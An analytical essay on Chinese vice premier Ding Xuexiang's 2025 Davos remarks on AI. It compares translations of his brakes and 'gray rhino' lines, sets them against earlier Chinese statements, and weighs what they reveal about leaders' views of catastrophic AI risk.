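# Ding Xuexiang's 2025 Davos remarks on AI and what they show about Chinese leaders' views of AI risk

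## What Ding said at Davos, in the speech and in the answer on AI

On 21 January 2025, Chinese vice premier Ding Xuexiang compared developing artificial intelligence to driving on an expressway, saying that a driver who cannot rely on the brakes will not dare to accelerate. In the same answer, given at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, he warned against disorderly competition between countries over AI. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, treats the remarks as a sign of heightened concern at the top of the Chinese state. *Ding Xuexiang reiterates China’s AI positions at Davos* (2025), a briefing from Trivium China, a firm that follows Chinese policy, treats them as a restatement of existing positions.

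The two readings differ over how much the remarks reveal about Chinese leaders' beliefs on catastrophic AI risk, the risk that AI causes vast harm through misuse or loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

People argue about Ding's comparison with driving partly because of his rank. He belongs to the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven-member body at the top of the Chinese Communist Party, and is executive vice premier, the premier's first-ranked deputy. He also heads the Central Science and Technology Commission, which makes him, as Concordia AI put it, China's top science and technology official. Because AI falls within his portfolio, his opinion of it is worth knowing, but it also means that in public he speaks for official policy as well as for himself.

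### The prepared address

Ding gave a speech and then took questions, and his remark about brakes came during the questions. The speech, *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism* (Ding, 2025), set out four tasks for the world and then three trends in the Chinese economy. He discussed AI under the third task, finding new sources of growth. He listed it with quantum technology and biomedicine as a flourishing field and urged countries to make the most of the opportunity.

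In the speech, Ding's only worry about AI was that poorer countries would miss out. He said the gaps between rich and poor countries in technology, digital access and AI were "still widening", and he wanted richer countries to help developing ones build AI and other infrastructure so that more of them could board "the fast train of digital economic development".

The obvious place for Ding to mention AI risk in the speech was his fourth task, tackling major global challenges, but his examples were climate change, food security and energy security. A little later he said that security and development "complement and reinforce each other". He used similar language about AI minutes afterwards, but in the speech he was talking about wars and regional conflicts. The World Economic Forum's transcript, Ding's *Davos 2025* (2025), ends with the speech and omits his answer on AI. Someone who read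 only the transcript would think that China's vice premier saw AI as a source of growth that raised a problem of how to share the benefits.

### The answer to Klaus Schwab

The fullest official record of Ding's answer on AI is the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025). It is a readout, an official summary written mostly in indirect speech. The text almost certainly comes from the Foreign Ministry, since another readout from that day appears on both the consulate's and the ministry's sites with the same title and time stamp. That readout, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ding Xuexiang on Improving Global Governance and Safeguarding the International Order* (2025), covers Ding's answer to a question on global governance.

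According to the readout, Ding was asked how AI and other innovation could better serve the well-being of all humanity. Cao (2025) reported in *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance*, for the state newspaper *China Daily*, that Klaus Schwab, the forum's founder, asked the question. The question, as worded, was about benefits, so Ding seems to have raised the dangers himself. He probably prepared what he said about them, because the answer includes a statistic, a policy formula and several elaborate images, though the officials who wrote the readout may have polished it.

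The first part of Ding's answer repeats the speech. He said that AI and other emerging technologies bring "revolutionary transformation" rather than gradual development. He also said that China owed its own progress to open cooperation and had scientific ties with more than 160 countries and regions. China, he said, was passing technology on to the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, so that innovation would not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

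Ding then turned to risk, saying that AI can drive development but "may also turn into a source of risks". He responded with a standard formula of Chinese policy, that the country must balance development and security. The Chinese word translated as "security" is *anquan* (安全), which can also mean "safety", so translators have to choose. The readout uses "development and security", while Concordia AI uses "development and safety" for the same idea. An English reader may take the first to be about national defence and the second to be about engineering. Both translations are acceptable, but they don't establish which kind of danger Ding had in mind. He illustrated the formula immediately afterwards with the comparison to brakes.

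Ding then said that China was building AI mainly to move the economy forward, modernise the country and give its more than 1.4 billion people a better life. He said China would not blindly copy others or engage in "excessive international competition". He added that it already had robust regulatory systems and was confident that it could manage the technology well.

Ding then turned to the rest of the world and no longer sounded confident. He said that governing AI was a challenge for everyone, and that if countries slid into disorderly competition, the result would be a "gray rhino" right in front of them. A gray rhino is a likely, visible and serious threat that people neglect, unlike an unforeseen "black swan". Ding applied the term to the competition, not to AI itself, so a government could agree with the whole warning and still think the technology quite manageable in calmer conditions.

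Ding said the United Nations had managed nuclear safety and biosecurity effectively for decades and should now play the central role in governing AI. He wanted all countries to take part in writing "strong and effective rules", which he said would make AI Ali Baba's treasure cave rather than Pandora's box.

### What the translations change

Several English versions of the answer exist. Cao quoted or paraphrased parts of it, and Concordia AI translated the key sentences. The state news agency Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier urges tech innovations for global benefit* (2025) covers most of it. The website Geopolitechs published what it called a "transcript" of the whole answer, but that text follows the readout point by point and sometimes uses the third person ("He stressed that"), so it is better read as an independent translation of the readout than as a record of the spoken words.

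| Version | If... | then... | China will not... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai | the driver is "not sure the brake is functional" | he "would not feel safe to step on the gas pedal" | "engage in excessive international competition" |
| Cao | "we don't have control over the brakes system" | "we can't confidently press the accelerator" | "engage in excessive competition" |
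| Geopolitechs | "the braking system is not well controlled" | "we cannot confidently step on the accelerator" | "engage in unrestrained international competition" |
| Concordia AI | "the braking system isn't under control" | "you can't step on the accelerator with confidence" | "engage in reckless international competition" |
| Xinhua | (left out) | (left out) | (left out) |

The versions of the brake remark agree about the consequence but differ slightly about the condition. In the official English, the driver is not sure that the brake works. In the other three, nobody has the brakes under proper control. The use of "control" in all three suggests that the Chinese sentence has it too, and that the ministry's translator smoothed an odd phrase into natural English. The difference has some bearing on policy, because doubt about the brakes calls for testing and inspection, while brakes that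 nobody controls need fixing first. Still, the difference is too small to make one version sound worried and another enthusiastic.

The choice of translation matters more for the sentence about competition. "Excessive" describes an amount, and competition can be excessive merely because it wastes money. "Unrestrained" suggests a lack of rules. "Reckless" goes further because it implies disregard for danger, so readers who see only that translation will think Ding is more worried about AI than the official English suggests. "Reckless" appears in the newsletter, which also presents the remarks as a sign of heightened concern. That is no reason to suspect bad faith, but an argument that Chinese officials are alarmed about AI should not rest on that word.

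The versions also differ on what China will not "blindly follow": "others' practices" in the readout, "other nations" in Cao's article and "trends" in the Geopolitechs version. The first two sound like a refusal to join America's AI race, while the third could be just a promise not to chase fashions.

The English versions also differ just before Ding mentions brakes, though this difference has attracted less notice. In the official readout, he promises to "keep innovation from going astray", which concerns its direction. In Geopolitechs' version, he promises the "right degree" of innovation, which implies that there can be too much. If Geopolitechs' wording is closer to the Chinese, the passage is somewhat more cautious than the official English.

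### The logic of the brakes comparison

The comparison implies that a sensible driver accelerates only when confident in the brakes. It does not establish whether a driver with good brakes should accelerate.

Ding's comparison fits two quite different policies because it leaves open how good the brakes are. An official who thinks they are poor will conclude that the car should slow down until someone has repaired them, while one who thinks they are good, or soon will be, will conclude that the car can go faster.

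Elsewhere in the answer, Ding did indicate whether the brakes work, and he distinguished two cases. He said China has regulatory systems at home and is confident in them, so there the brakes work and the comparison gives no reason to slow down. Between countries, he saw the risk of a disorderly race and no strong rules yet, so someone still has to build the brakes. Taken with the rest of the answer, the comparison supports acceleration inside China and caution in the competition among states. This position is also convenient for a government that is behind in a race or wants its rivals to slow down, but that does not make it insincere.

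The comparison also assumes that the driver wants to go fast. It values brakes because they make speed possible, and it leaves out the question of whether to make the journey at all. It further assumes that brakes for this car can exist. People who fear loss of control doubt this, because they worry that no one yet knows how to build reliable brakes for sufficiently capable systems. If Ding shares that doubt, the comparison he chose obscures it.

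Chinese officials have continued to use similar images, often emphasizing development more than caution. Chen Gang, the Communist Party secretary of the Guangxi region, told a meeting of Chinese and Southeast Asian AI ministers in September 2026 that risk was no reason to give up developing AI, and that one must learn to use both the accelerator and the brake, according to 凤凰网's *我们不能因为有风险而放弃人工智能的发展* (2026). Chen was arguing against stopping, and he did not make the brake a precondition for speed, as Ding did. Two months earlier, Xi Jinping had expressed a similar balance by comparing AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, as 央视网's *面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026) recounts.

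### The risks Ding named and the risks he left out

The readout is often quoted on the dangers of AI, but it mentions few specific ones. Ding named a widening technology gap between rich and poor, innovation that goes astray, and disorderly competition between states. He also used the general phrase "source of risks" and the images of Pandora's box and a car, without saying what harms he had in mind. He did not mention loss of control, human extinction, AI weapons, or the use of AI by criminals or terrorists.

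Ding came closest to raising catastrophic risk when he mentioned nuclear safety and biosecurity. Failures in these fields can kill very many people, and an official who saw AI as just another consumer technology would be unlikely to mention them. But he cited them as examples of successful UN management, to support a bigger role for the UN, and did not compare the scale of their dangers with AI's. The passage is consistent with serious concern about catastrophic AI risk, but he could have said it without having that concern.

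On the official record, Ding's gravest language that day was about war between states, not AI. *Ding Xuexiang on Improving Global Governance and Safeguarding the International Order* (2025), from the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, records his answer on global governance, in which he said that a divided world might relapse into confrontation and even war, and that the consequences "would be unimaginable".

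A topic's absence from a readout is weaker evidence than its absence from a transcript, because officials choose what goes into a summary. Xinhua's English report on this answer, for example, omitted both the brakes comparison and the promise to avoid excessive competition, the two lines that foreign readers have found most interesting. Cao's article may have added wording, since it calls Pandora's box a box "of uncontrollable risks", which would bring Ding much closer to raising loss of control. That phrase is outside the quotation marks and doesn't appear in the readout, Geopolitechs or Xinhua, so it is more likely Cao's gloss than part of Ding's speech, though Ding may have said something similar on stage.

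In September 2026, twenty months after Davos, Ding was still a vice premier and a member of the Standing Committee. He said at the Eastern Economic Forum in Russia that it was vital that AI always remain under human control, according to 俄羅斯衛星通訊社's *丁薛祥：確保人工智能始終能夠處於人類的掌控之中至關重要* (2026). The Davos readout contains no such sentence.

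## How the wording compares with earlier Chinese statements

Concordia AI's and Trivium China's readings both depend on how Ding's words compare with what Chinese officials had said before. If he only repeated the existing Chinese line on AI, his answer shows little more than that the line still held in January 2025, but he or his colleagues presumably had a reason for any departure from it.

### How analysts read official phrases

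Chinese leaders build their public statements largely from set phrases called *tifa* (提法). The leadership announces a phrase and officials repeat it word for word to show loyalty, according to *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study by the American think tank RAND. Party leaders hold that rewording a *tifa* changes its meaning. Ding's phrase "balancing development and security" is a *tifa*.

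Because Chinese officials repeat themselves so much, outsiders look for changes in their wording. Miller's *Valedictory* traces this technique to analysts who studied Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, and whose successors applied it to China. The China Media Project (2012), a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, argued that even very subtle changes in vocabulary can signal a change in the country's politics.

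Comparing official statements can show that the official line has changed, but not what a leader privately believes, because the same words may serve several purposes. For example, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on the risks of advanced AI, in November 2023. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Sheehan (2024) noted that China may have signed because it shared the declaration's concerns or because it wanted to keep its place in international discussions.

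Analysts can also see changes that aren't there. The China Media Project has itself warned of "myopia and over-sensitivity" in close readings, after observers compared two years of speeches on Taiwan by the senior official Wang Huning and thought they heard a new tone. This risk is greater with Ding's answer because much of it is metaphor. An official may replace a double-edged sword with a car on an expressway without changing his view of AI.

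### Four earlier statements

The closest precedents are four statements on AI from the eighteen months before Ding's remarks. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, addressed the Security Council. Xi Jinping introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which set out China's principles for other governments. Premier Li Qiang, the second-ranking member of the Standing Committee, answered a question at Davos in 2024, and the Party's Central Committee included a clause on AI safety in a major policy decision.

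| Speaker | Date | Audience | Risk named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Jun | 18 July 2023 | UN Security Council | Terrorist misuse, autonomous killing, "risks beyond human control" |
| Xi Jinping (Global AI Governance Initiative) | October 2023 | Foreign governments | Misuse by terrorists and criminals, loss of human control |
| Li Qiang | 16 January 2024 | World Economic Forum | Machines controlling humans, risks to security and ethics |
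| Central Committee (Third Plenum decision) | July 2024 | Party and state bodies | AI safety, not further defined |
| Ding Xuexiang | 21 January 2025 | World Economic Forum | Disorderly competition between countries, an unspecified "source of risks" |

Zhang spoke at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, as Reuters reported in *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’*. Zhang (2023) said in *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* that the effects of AI might exceed the limits of human understanding and that the world must stop the technology from becoming a "runaway wild horse". He wanted countries to set up warning systems and test AI throughout its life cycle, and he said people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments".

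Zhang mentioned a stop button to describe an emergency in which people need to halt an AI system, while Ding was explaining that reliable brakes let a driver go faster. Zhang came much closer to describing loss of control, and he did so eighteen months earlier.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used similar language in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which Xi backed. The ministry asked the organisations that develop AI to ensure that it "always remains under human control". It also asked governments to put equal emphasis on development and security, and to work together against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals.

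Sheehan found the phrase about human control in non-binding ethical norms that an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issued in September 2021. Two years later, the top leadership had adopted it. Sheehan distinguishes it from an older formula, that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", which senior leaders had used for years. He thinks they mostly meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. In a Chinese document, "under human control" is therefore more likely than "controllable" to refer to the danger that an AI system escapes its operators.

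Premier Li's appearance at Davos in January 2024 followed almost the same pattern as Ding's a year later. Li mentioned AI once in his prepared address, listing it with cloud computing, big data and blockchain as a technology that would help the Chinese economy grow (Li 2024, *Davos 2024*). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #9* reports that he raised the risks afterwards, in a long reply to a question about China's role in governing AI. Ding also left the risks out of his speech and raised them in his answer, but given Li's example, this is no sign of either spontaneity or reluctance.

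Li's reply was blunter than anything in the readout of Ding's remarks. He said that humans must control machines instead of having machines control humans, according to Caixin's *China Premier Says Humans Must Control Machines in AI Development* (2024). Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper, quotes him as calling for "a red line that must not be crossed". He was less alarmed elsewhere in his remarks. *From Sam Altman to António Guterres* (Whiting, 2024) reports that he called AI a double-edged sword "like other technologies" and attributed fear of it to "certain quarters". Concordia AI pointed out that he announced no new policy and that the Shanghai expert committees he cited dated from 2019 and 2022.

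Unlike the other statements, the Third Plenum decision had a mainly domestic audience. The Third Plenum, a Central Committee meeting held about once every five years, sets economic and social policy. In the decision's official English text, the Committee pledged to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". This pledge takes up only half a sentence in a document with sixty numbered items, but lower Party bodies have to carry out the decision, unlike a speech at Davos.

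The clause appears in an item on public security, after disaster relief, food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Sheehan infers from this placement that the Party meant large-scale threats to the public, not politically sensitive chatbot output, which the decision covers elsewhere. He found the follow-up documents less clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an article in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for research on "frontier safety technology" for large models. A study guide for Party members came closer to Ding's theme. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) reports that the guide told members that development must not come at the expense of safety.

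### Concordia AI's case for something new

Concordia AI acknowledges that Li had stressed AI safety at Davos before Ding did, but says Ding was the first to apply either "gray rhino" or "disorderly competition" to international competition over AI. It adds that top officials have rarely called a specific risk a gray rhino, and that earlier uses of the term in finance accompanied concrete government action. It takes this as a sign of "a heightened sense of concern" and of Beijing's continuing hope of avoiding an unrestrained AI arms race. It also acknowledges that the remarks fit China's usual calls for cooperation and its criticism of American export controls.

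The earlier statements support the claim that the wording was new. Neither expression occurs in Zhang's speech, the Initiative, the Third Plenum decision or the published reports of Li's answer. The idea behind "disorderly competition" is older. In his prepared address of 2024, Li said that the technological revolution had made countries both partners and competitors, and that only cooperation would "keep the competition healthy". Li was talking about science and technology in general, while Ding applied the idea to AI and described what would happen if the competition became unhealthy.

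Earlier Chinese complaints about rivalry were mostly that some countries were keeping others out. Zhang accused "a certain developed country", plainly the United States, of forming "exclusive small clubs" to obstruct other countries' technology. The Initiative makes the same objection more politely. A month before Davos, Zhang's successor, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that AI was not a cake for a small group of people, as Minlu Zhang (2024) reported in *China's envoy* for *China Daily*. Ding warned instead that countries might race one another into danger, a risk that would remain even if everyone had equal access to chips.

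Ding may have put this more strongly on stage than the readout indicates. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, quotes the English wording from C-SPAN's video of the session, presumably an interpreter's. In that version, the sentence begins "If we allow this reckless competition among countries to continue". Concordia AI also used "reckless", but in translating a different sentence, Ding's promise about China's own conduct. "Continue" matters more because it implies that the dangerous race has already started, whereas in the readout countries have yet to descend into it.

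### What "gray rhino" meant in Chinese finance

The finance precedent is the most testable part of Concordia AI's argument, because the label entered Chinese policy language at a known moment. The American policy analyst Michele Wucker coined the term and published a book about it in 2016. *People's Daily* took it up in an editorial in July 2017, two days after the National Financial Work Conference, a five-yearly meeting that sets financial policy, according to Leng, in *Beijing watches out for ‘grey rhino’ and ‘black swan’*. The rhino in question was debt. SAIF's *Identifying 'gray rhinos' key to reducing their risk* (2017), from a Shanghai finance school, gives a list that the Party's top economic policy office drew up:

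- shadow banking, meaning lending outside the regular banks
- the property bubble
- high debt at state-owned firms
- local government debt
- illegal fundraising

The label was accompanied by government action. At the July conference, the leadership set up a Financial Stability and Development Committee to coordinate the banking, securities and insurance regulators, whose rivalry had left regulatory gaps. *China's National Financial Work Conference raises debt issue to top-priority status* (2017), a review by the Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT, adds that Xi criticised shadow lending and indebted state firms at the conference. SHINE's *China targets 'gray rhinos' in financial sector* later reported notable progress, mainly against shadow banks.

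But much of the action on financial risk came before the label. Caixin's *Finance Should Return to Common Sense, Original Purpose* (2017) dates the growing priority of financial risk to a policy conference in December 2016, seven months before the *People's Daily* editorial. BOFIT likewise describes a harder line on corporate debt that the leadership had recently adopted. When Axios (2017) explained the term to American readers in December 2017, a crackdown on the conglomerates Anbang, Fosun, HNA and Wanda was already under way. In finance, then, officials used "gray rhino" for a problem they had already decided to tackle, not as an early warning.

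The label was also compatible with official confidence. Xinhua's *Watch out for 'grey rhino' in jungle of financial risks* (2017) warned about debt but also assured readers that financial risks were "generally under control". Ding combined alarm and reassurance in much the same way.

The comparison with AI is also weaker because Chinese regulators had authority over the banks, insurers and state firms that had run up the debt, while no Chinese agency has authority over a race between countries. When the debt was called a gray rhino, both the regulators and the companies they targeted knew what to expect. Ding named no targets and announced no new committee, and the remedy he proposed, UN rules, depends on other governments. The finance episode gives some reason to take the phrase seriously, but it is one episode in one sector and a poor guide to what Beijing would do about a danger it can't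 regulate by itself.

How rare the "gray rhino" label is depends largely on who is using it. By November 2017, Caixin was describing it as entering everyday conversation. According to Yicai Global's *Economic, Financial Market Volatility Poses Biggest Gray Rhino Threat to China*, an official at the foreign-exchange regulator applied it to market volatility and thought that such threats could never be eliminated. Concordia AI's claim that the label is rare concerns only top officials. It is plausible for them, but the newsletter gives no list of earlier uses to check it against.

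### Trivium China's case for repetition

In a briefing published two days after Ding spoke, Trivium China described him in the headline as "reiterating" China's positions on AI. Trivium saw an unspoken message in his remarks, that China is not the United States on AI policy, and explained that China had gradually taken distinct positions on the technology's development, regulation and security. The rest of the briefing is for subscribers only. The public part contains only the start of Trivium's explanation and doesn't address Concordia AI's point about the gray rhino.

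Trivium is largely right about Ding's policy positions. Zhang and Li had both called AI a double-edged sword, and Ding's description of it as a driving force that may become a source of risks has the same meaning. Zhang and the Foreign Ministry had both paired development with security. Zhang had asked for the UN to play the central coordinating role. In the Initiative, the ministry had supported talks on a new international institution to govern AI, which went further than Ding did in the readout. All of them wanted poorer countries to have a larger share of the benefits.

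Besides the warning about competition, Ding added a promise that China itself would not compete excessively, so he was limiting China's conduct as well as making demands on others. He didn't define "excessive", so it would be hard to show that China had broken the promise. He also cited nuclear safety and biosecurity as fields the UN had managed well, a comparison that appears in neither Zhang's speech nor the Initiative. These few additions mostly supply new arguments for old positions. Trivium's reading is therefore the better one on China's policy, but there is some reason to prefer Concordia AI's on how urgently Chinese leaders talk about an AI race.

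### Who had named loss of control

Neither reading gives much attention to what Ding left out. Zhang had spoken of risks beyond human control, the Initiative included a principle on human control, and Li had made it a red line at Davos. Xi had also agreed with President Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, an agreement that Concordia AI counts among the concrete results of the two governments' talks on AI. Ding gave his answer two months later, and the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's readout of it contains nothing as direct.

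This is evidence against reading Ding's answer as the high point of official concern about catastrophic AI risk. Davos was an obvious place to repeat Li's red line if leaders had grown more worried about AI systems escaping control, but Ding apparently chose to talk about competition between states. Even if the readout is complete on this point, he may have seen no need to restate a principle that Xi had already endorsed, and leaving it out didn't withdraw it. Still, Li is a better source than Ding for showing that a Chinese leader had publicly named loss of control as a risk by January 2025.

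## The audience for the remarks and how others have used them

Ding spoke to foreign executives and officials the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration. China had much to gain that week from sounding responsible to them, whatever its leaders thought about AI. This is the main argument against treating his answer as evidence of what China's leaders believe, and it applies whether or not his wording was new.

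### A visit about trade and investment

Ding Xuexiang was due to travel from 19 to 24 January 2025 at the invitation of Schwab and the Swiss and Dutch governments, Ding Yazhi reported in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* (*把脉世界经济,应对多项风险,2025达沃斯论坛聚焦五大主题*). The reporter expected more than 1,600 business leaders at the forum, and the World Economic Forum (2025) put total attendance at close to 3,000.

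Much of Ding's prepared address was for the business leaders. He said that China had cut its list of restrictions on foreign investment from 190 items in 2013 to 27, and that it did not seek a trade surplus. He admitted that foreign firms might still meet "invisible barriers and hidden hurdles" when they bid for government contracts, and promised them equal treatment. He also warned of imminent tariff wars. He opened by recalling Xi's speech at Davos eight years earlier, in which Xi defended globalisation in the week of Trump's first inauguration.

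The trip's results were also largely economic. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed an upgrade of the free trade agreement with Switzerland, closer cooperation on innovation, finance and culture, and joint support for free trade (*Spokesperson Mao Ning of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs Holds Regular Press Conference*, 2025).

On the day Ding spoke, China's state news agency published an interview with a senior forum official under the headline *China makes positive contributions to AI global governance* (Xinhua, 2025). China was therefore already presenting itself at Davos as a responsible AI power, and Ding's answer fitted that effort.

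### What China stood to gain

Each of Ding's proposals on AI also served the Chinese state's interests. UN-led rules would give China, and the many developing countries that often vote with it, a say over a technology that American companies led. Sharing AI with poorer countries wins China customers and diplomatic support. Ending disorderly competition would help whichever country was behind, and American export controls were keeping the most advanced AI chips from Chinese firms.

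Ding's warning about the AI race supports the case against export controls, though the official readout of his answer doesn't mention them. If the race is dangerous, controls meant to win it seem to add to the danger. Chinese commentators have contrasted the US and Chinese governments more openly. In *Divergence without divorce*, Chen and Chen (2025) criticised Washington for demanding 15 per cent of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from AI chips sold to China. They called this a policy about revenue rather than risk, and pointed out that China had meanwhile proposed a global action plan for AI.

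Ding's answer on global governance, given at the same session, had a similar purpose. According to the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, he called China "a responsible major country", condemned the "Cold War mentality" and said that major countries must lead by example. Promising not to compete excessively over AI would be one way to do that.

China's interests explain Ding's remark about brakes less well. The remark supports no particular Chinese demand on chips or at the UN, and Schwab had asked about benefits rather than risks. But it does make China look careful, and Ding followed it with an assurance that Chinese regulation was sound, which investors would have welcomed.

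### Why cheap talk is weak evidence

Cheap talk is a statement that has little downside for the speaker, whether or not it is sincere. It is weak evidence of belief because people who don't hold the belief can make it as easily as people who do.

Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Chinese leaders are seriously worried about catastrophic AI risk. Suppose also that there was a 90 per cent chance that worried leaders would have had Ding make these remarks, and an 80 per cent chance that unworried leaders would have, since the remarks were useful anyway. The observer should then raise the estimate to only about 53 per cent. If the remarks had carried serious disadvantages, so that the chance for unworried leaders was just 30 per cent, the estimate should rise to 75 per cent.

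Ding's remarks committed China to little. He announced no spending, no limits on Chinese developers and no inspections. His promise to avoid excessive competition was too vague to constrain China much.

None of this shows that Ding was insincere. A government that truly feared an AI race would also ask for common rules and for restraint from its rivals. A country that is behind may have more reason to fear the race, because it has less influence over how the leading country behaves. Because the remarks also serve China's interests, they add little evidence that its leaders are concerned about AI risk, but they aren't evidence against it.

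Statements that don't bind the speaker can also be informative when the speaker and the listener share some interests. China and the United States would both suffer from an AI disaster that crossed borders, so each has some reason to be honest with the other about fearing one. But China would benefit from slower American AI development even if it had no such fear, and an American listener can't tell from Ding's words alone which motive produced them.

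### Readers at home

The best reply to the argument from audience is that Ding's audience also included Chinese officials. They take guidance from what members of the Standing Committee say in public, especially when the speaker oversees the policy in question, as Ding does. If the government published the answer at home, it was also telling its own officials how to talk about AI.

The Chinese government evidently published the line about brakes in Chinese too. Brian Tse, the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI, later quoted it in *Time*. Longterm Wiki's copy of the article, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously*, preserves the link behind the quotation, which leads to the Chinese-language website of the State Council, China's cabinet. The English version on Geopolitechs also seems to derive from a Chinese readout. So the government was not hiding from its own public what Ding had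 told foreigners about brakes.

However, publication on a government website is weak evidence that the remarks were meant for a domestic audience, and it is unclear how prominently *People's Daily* or state television carried the answer. Coverage in English-language state media doesn't show this, because it is written mainly for foreigners. Officials who read the answer would also have found a familiar instruction to balance development and security. The Chinese text makes it less likely that the remarks were only for show, but it did not give officials a new order to slow down.

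### What the press stressed

The state media's main reports presented Ding's speech as a call for global cooperation rather than a warning about AI. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier calls for multilateralism at Davos* (2025) led with multilateralism and open development, and Global Times' *Chinese Vice Premier calls for multilateralism, inclusive development at WEF* led with tariff wars and global cooperation. *China Daily*'s *Global unity stressed at Davos* (Cao and Xing, 2025) opened with the "unimaginable" consequences of a divided world, first mentioned AI about halfway through, and left out both the brakes and the gray rhino. The two executives it quoted, from the cosmetics company L'Oréal and the property firm JLL, talked about expanding in China.

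Xinhua and *China Daily* also each ran a separate article on the AI answer, so their editors thought it was worth reporting, though they treated it as the second story of the day. Xinhua's headline was about the benefits of technology, while Cao's *China Daily* article had "responsible AI global governance" in its headline and quoted the line about brakes.

Two outlets outside the central state media emphasized different parts of Ding's speech. The *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, focused the headline of its live blog on AI: *Ding warns Davos AI can be 'Ali Baba's cave' or Pandora's box* (Bela, Chen and colleagues). The business publication Caixin led with foreign investment, and Caixin Global's *China Will Treat Foreign and Domestic Firms Equally, Vice Premier Tells Davos* (2025) describes the speech as a show of the leadership's "determination to reassure foreign investors".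 The difference probably reflects the two readerships more than any disagreement about Ding, since a striking image suits a live blog and market access matters to business readers.

Xue Lan, dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University, discussed Ding's speech with CGTN, China's international state broadcaster. Xue is an expert on AI governance and now helps lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. But he listed AI third among Ding's themes, after globalisation and Chinese growth. He also took Ding's remarks on openness as "a tacit response" to Trump's tariff threat.

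Xue described development and safety as "two wheels" of China's approach to AI. This image is less cautious than Ding's comparison of safety to brakes, because wheels carry a car forward. Xue also said that China would use AI for people's benefit rather than "blindly compete for big models."

The official readout does not mention big models. If Xue understood Ding correctly, the promise to avoid excessive competition was at least partly about industrial strategy. China would use AI across its economy and leave others to spend heavily on the largest systems. A government might choose this strategy because it was short of chips or expected better returns, even if it did not fear a catastrophe.

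### Tse's use of the brakes line

In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (August 2025), Tse responded to an argument he had met in American policy and technology circles, that China doesn't care about AI safety, so the United States can't risk caring either. He wrote that "true speed requires control" and quoted Ding's comparison, that a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes are under control. He concluded that for Chinese leaders safety "isn't a constraint; it's a prerequisite".

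Tse's reading of the sentence he quoted is fair. Ding did make working brakes a condition of accelerating with confidence, and Tse didn't claim that Ding wanted to stop. The quotation is also enough to refute the idea that Chinese leaders never mention safety.

But the quotation leaves out Ding's confidence in China's existing regulation and his mainly economic reasons for developing AI. An American who wanted to race could cite that confidence to argue that Ding was explaining why China could go fast. The omitted parts don't reverse Tse's point, but they make the quotation weaker evidence that safety concerns are holding China back.

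Tse also left Ding's warning about disorderly competition out of the quotation, though it would have helped his case. He wanted the two governments to resume their talks on AI risk, last held in May 2024, and the warning is more directly relevant to that than Ding's remark about brakes.

Tse runs Concordia AI and used its translation, so his article does not independently confirm the organisation's reading of the speech. Most of the evidence he cited, however, concerned Chinese regulation, technical standards and emergency planning, which take more effort than including a sentence in a speech at Davos.

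### The gray rhino as an offer to cooperate

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, quoted a different part of the answer. The quotation appears in two versions of a memo that collects Chinese statements as evidence of a desire to coordinate on AI. The April 2026 version listed Ding's gray rhino warning first, above Xi's agreement with Biden on nuclear weapons. By July, it was second, below a new speech in which Xi spoke of preventing loss of control.

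MIRI's memo makes Ding sound more willing to act than the official readout does. In the memo, he says "we stand ready" to take part in writing robust rules under the UN. The readout, from the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, includes only the more impersonal statement that it is important to support the UN and formulate rules. The memo's wording probably comes from an interpreter's English, and the officials who wrote the readout may simply have shortened what he said.

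MIRI's quotation begins after Ding says he is confident in Chinese regulation, so he sounds more alarmed about AI in general than he does in the full answer. His confidence in regulation at home is still consistent with wanting rules between countries. The quotation also omits China's promise not to compete excessively. Including it would have strengthened MIRI's case, because an offer to cooperate is more credible from a government that accepts some restraint itself.

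Ding proposed talks among all countries with the UN at the centre. He did not offer a direct agreement with the United States, limits on the most capable systems or inspection of Chinese laboratories. This part of the speech is good evidence that China wanted to appear open to negotiation, but it does not show what China would accept.

The possibility that Ding was insincere is less of a problem for MIRI's argument than for claims about what Chinese leaders believe. Another government can test an offer to negotiate by taking it up, without first knowing whether he meant it. A public offer is also somewhat awkward to withdraw.

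### Doubts about the speech and about Chinese diplomacy

Among named commentators, Trivium China came closest to scepticism about these remarks. It objected that Ding was repeating known positions, but did not accuse him of insincerity. Other writers have expressed broader doubts that apply to the speech only indirectly.

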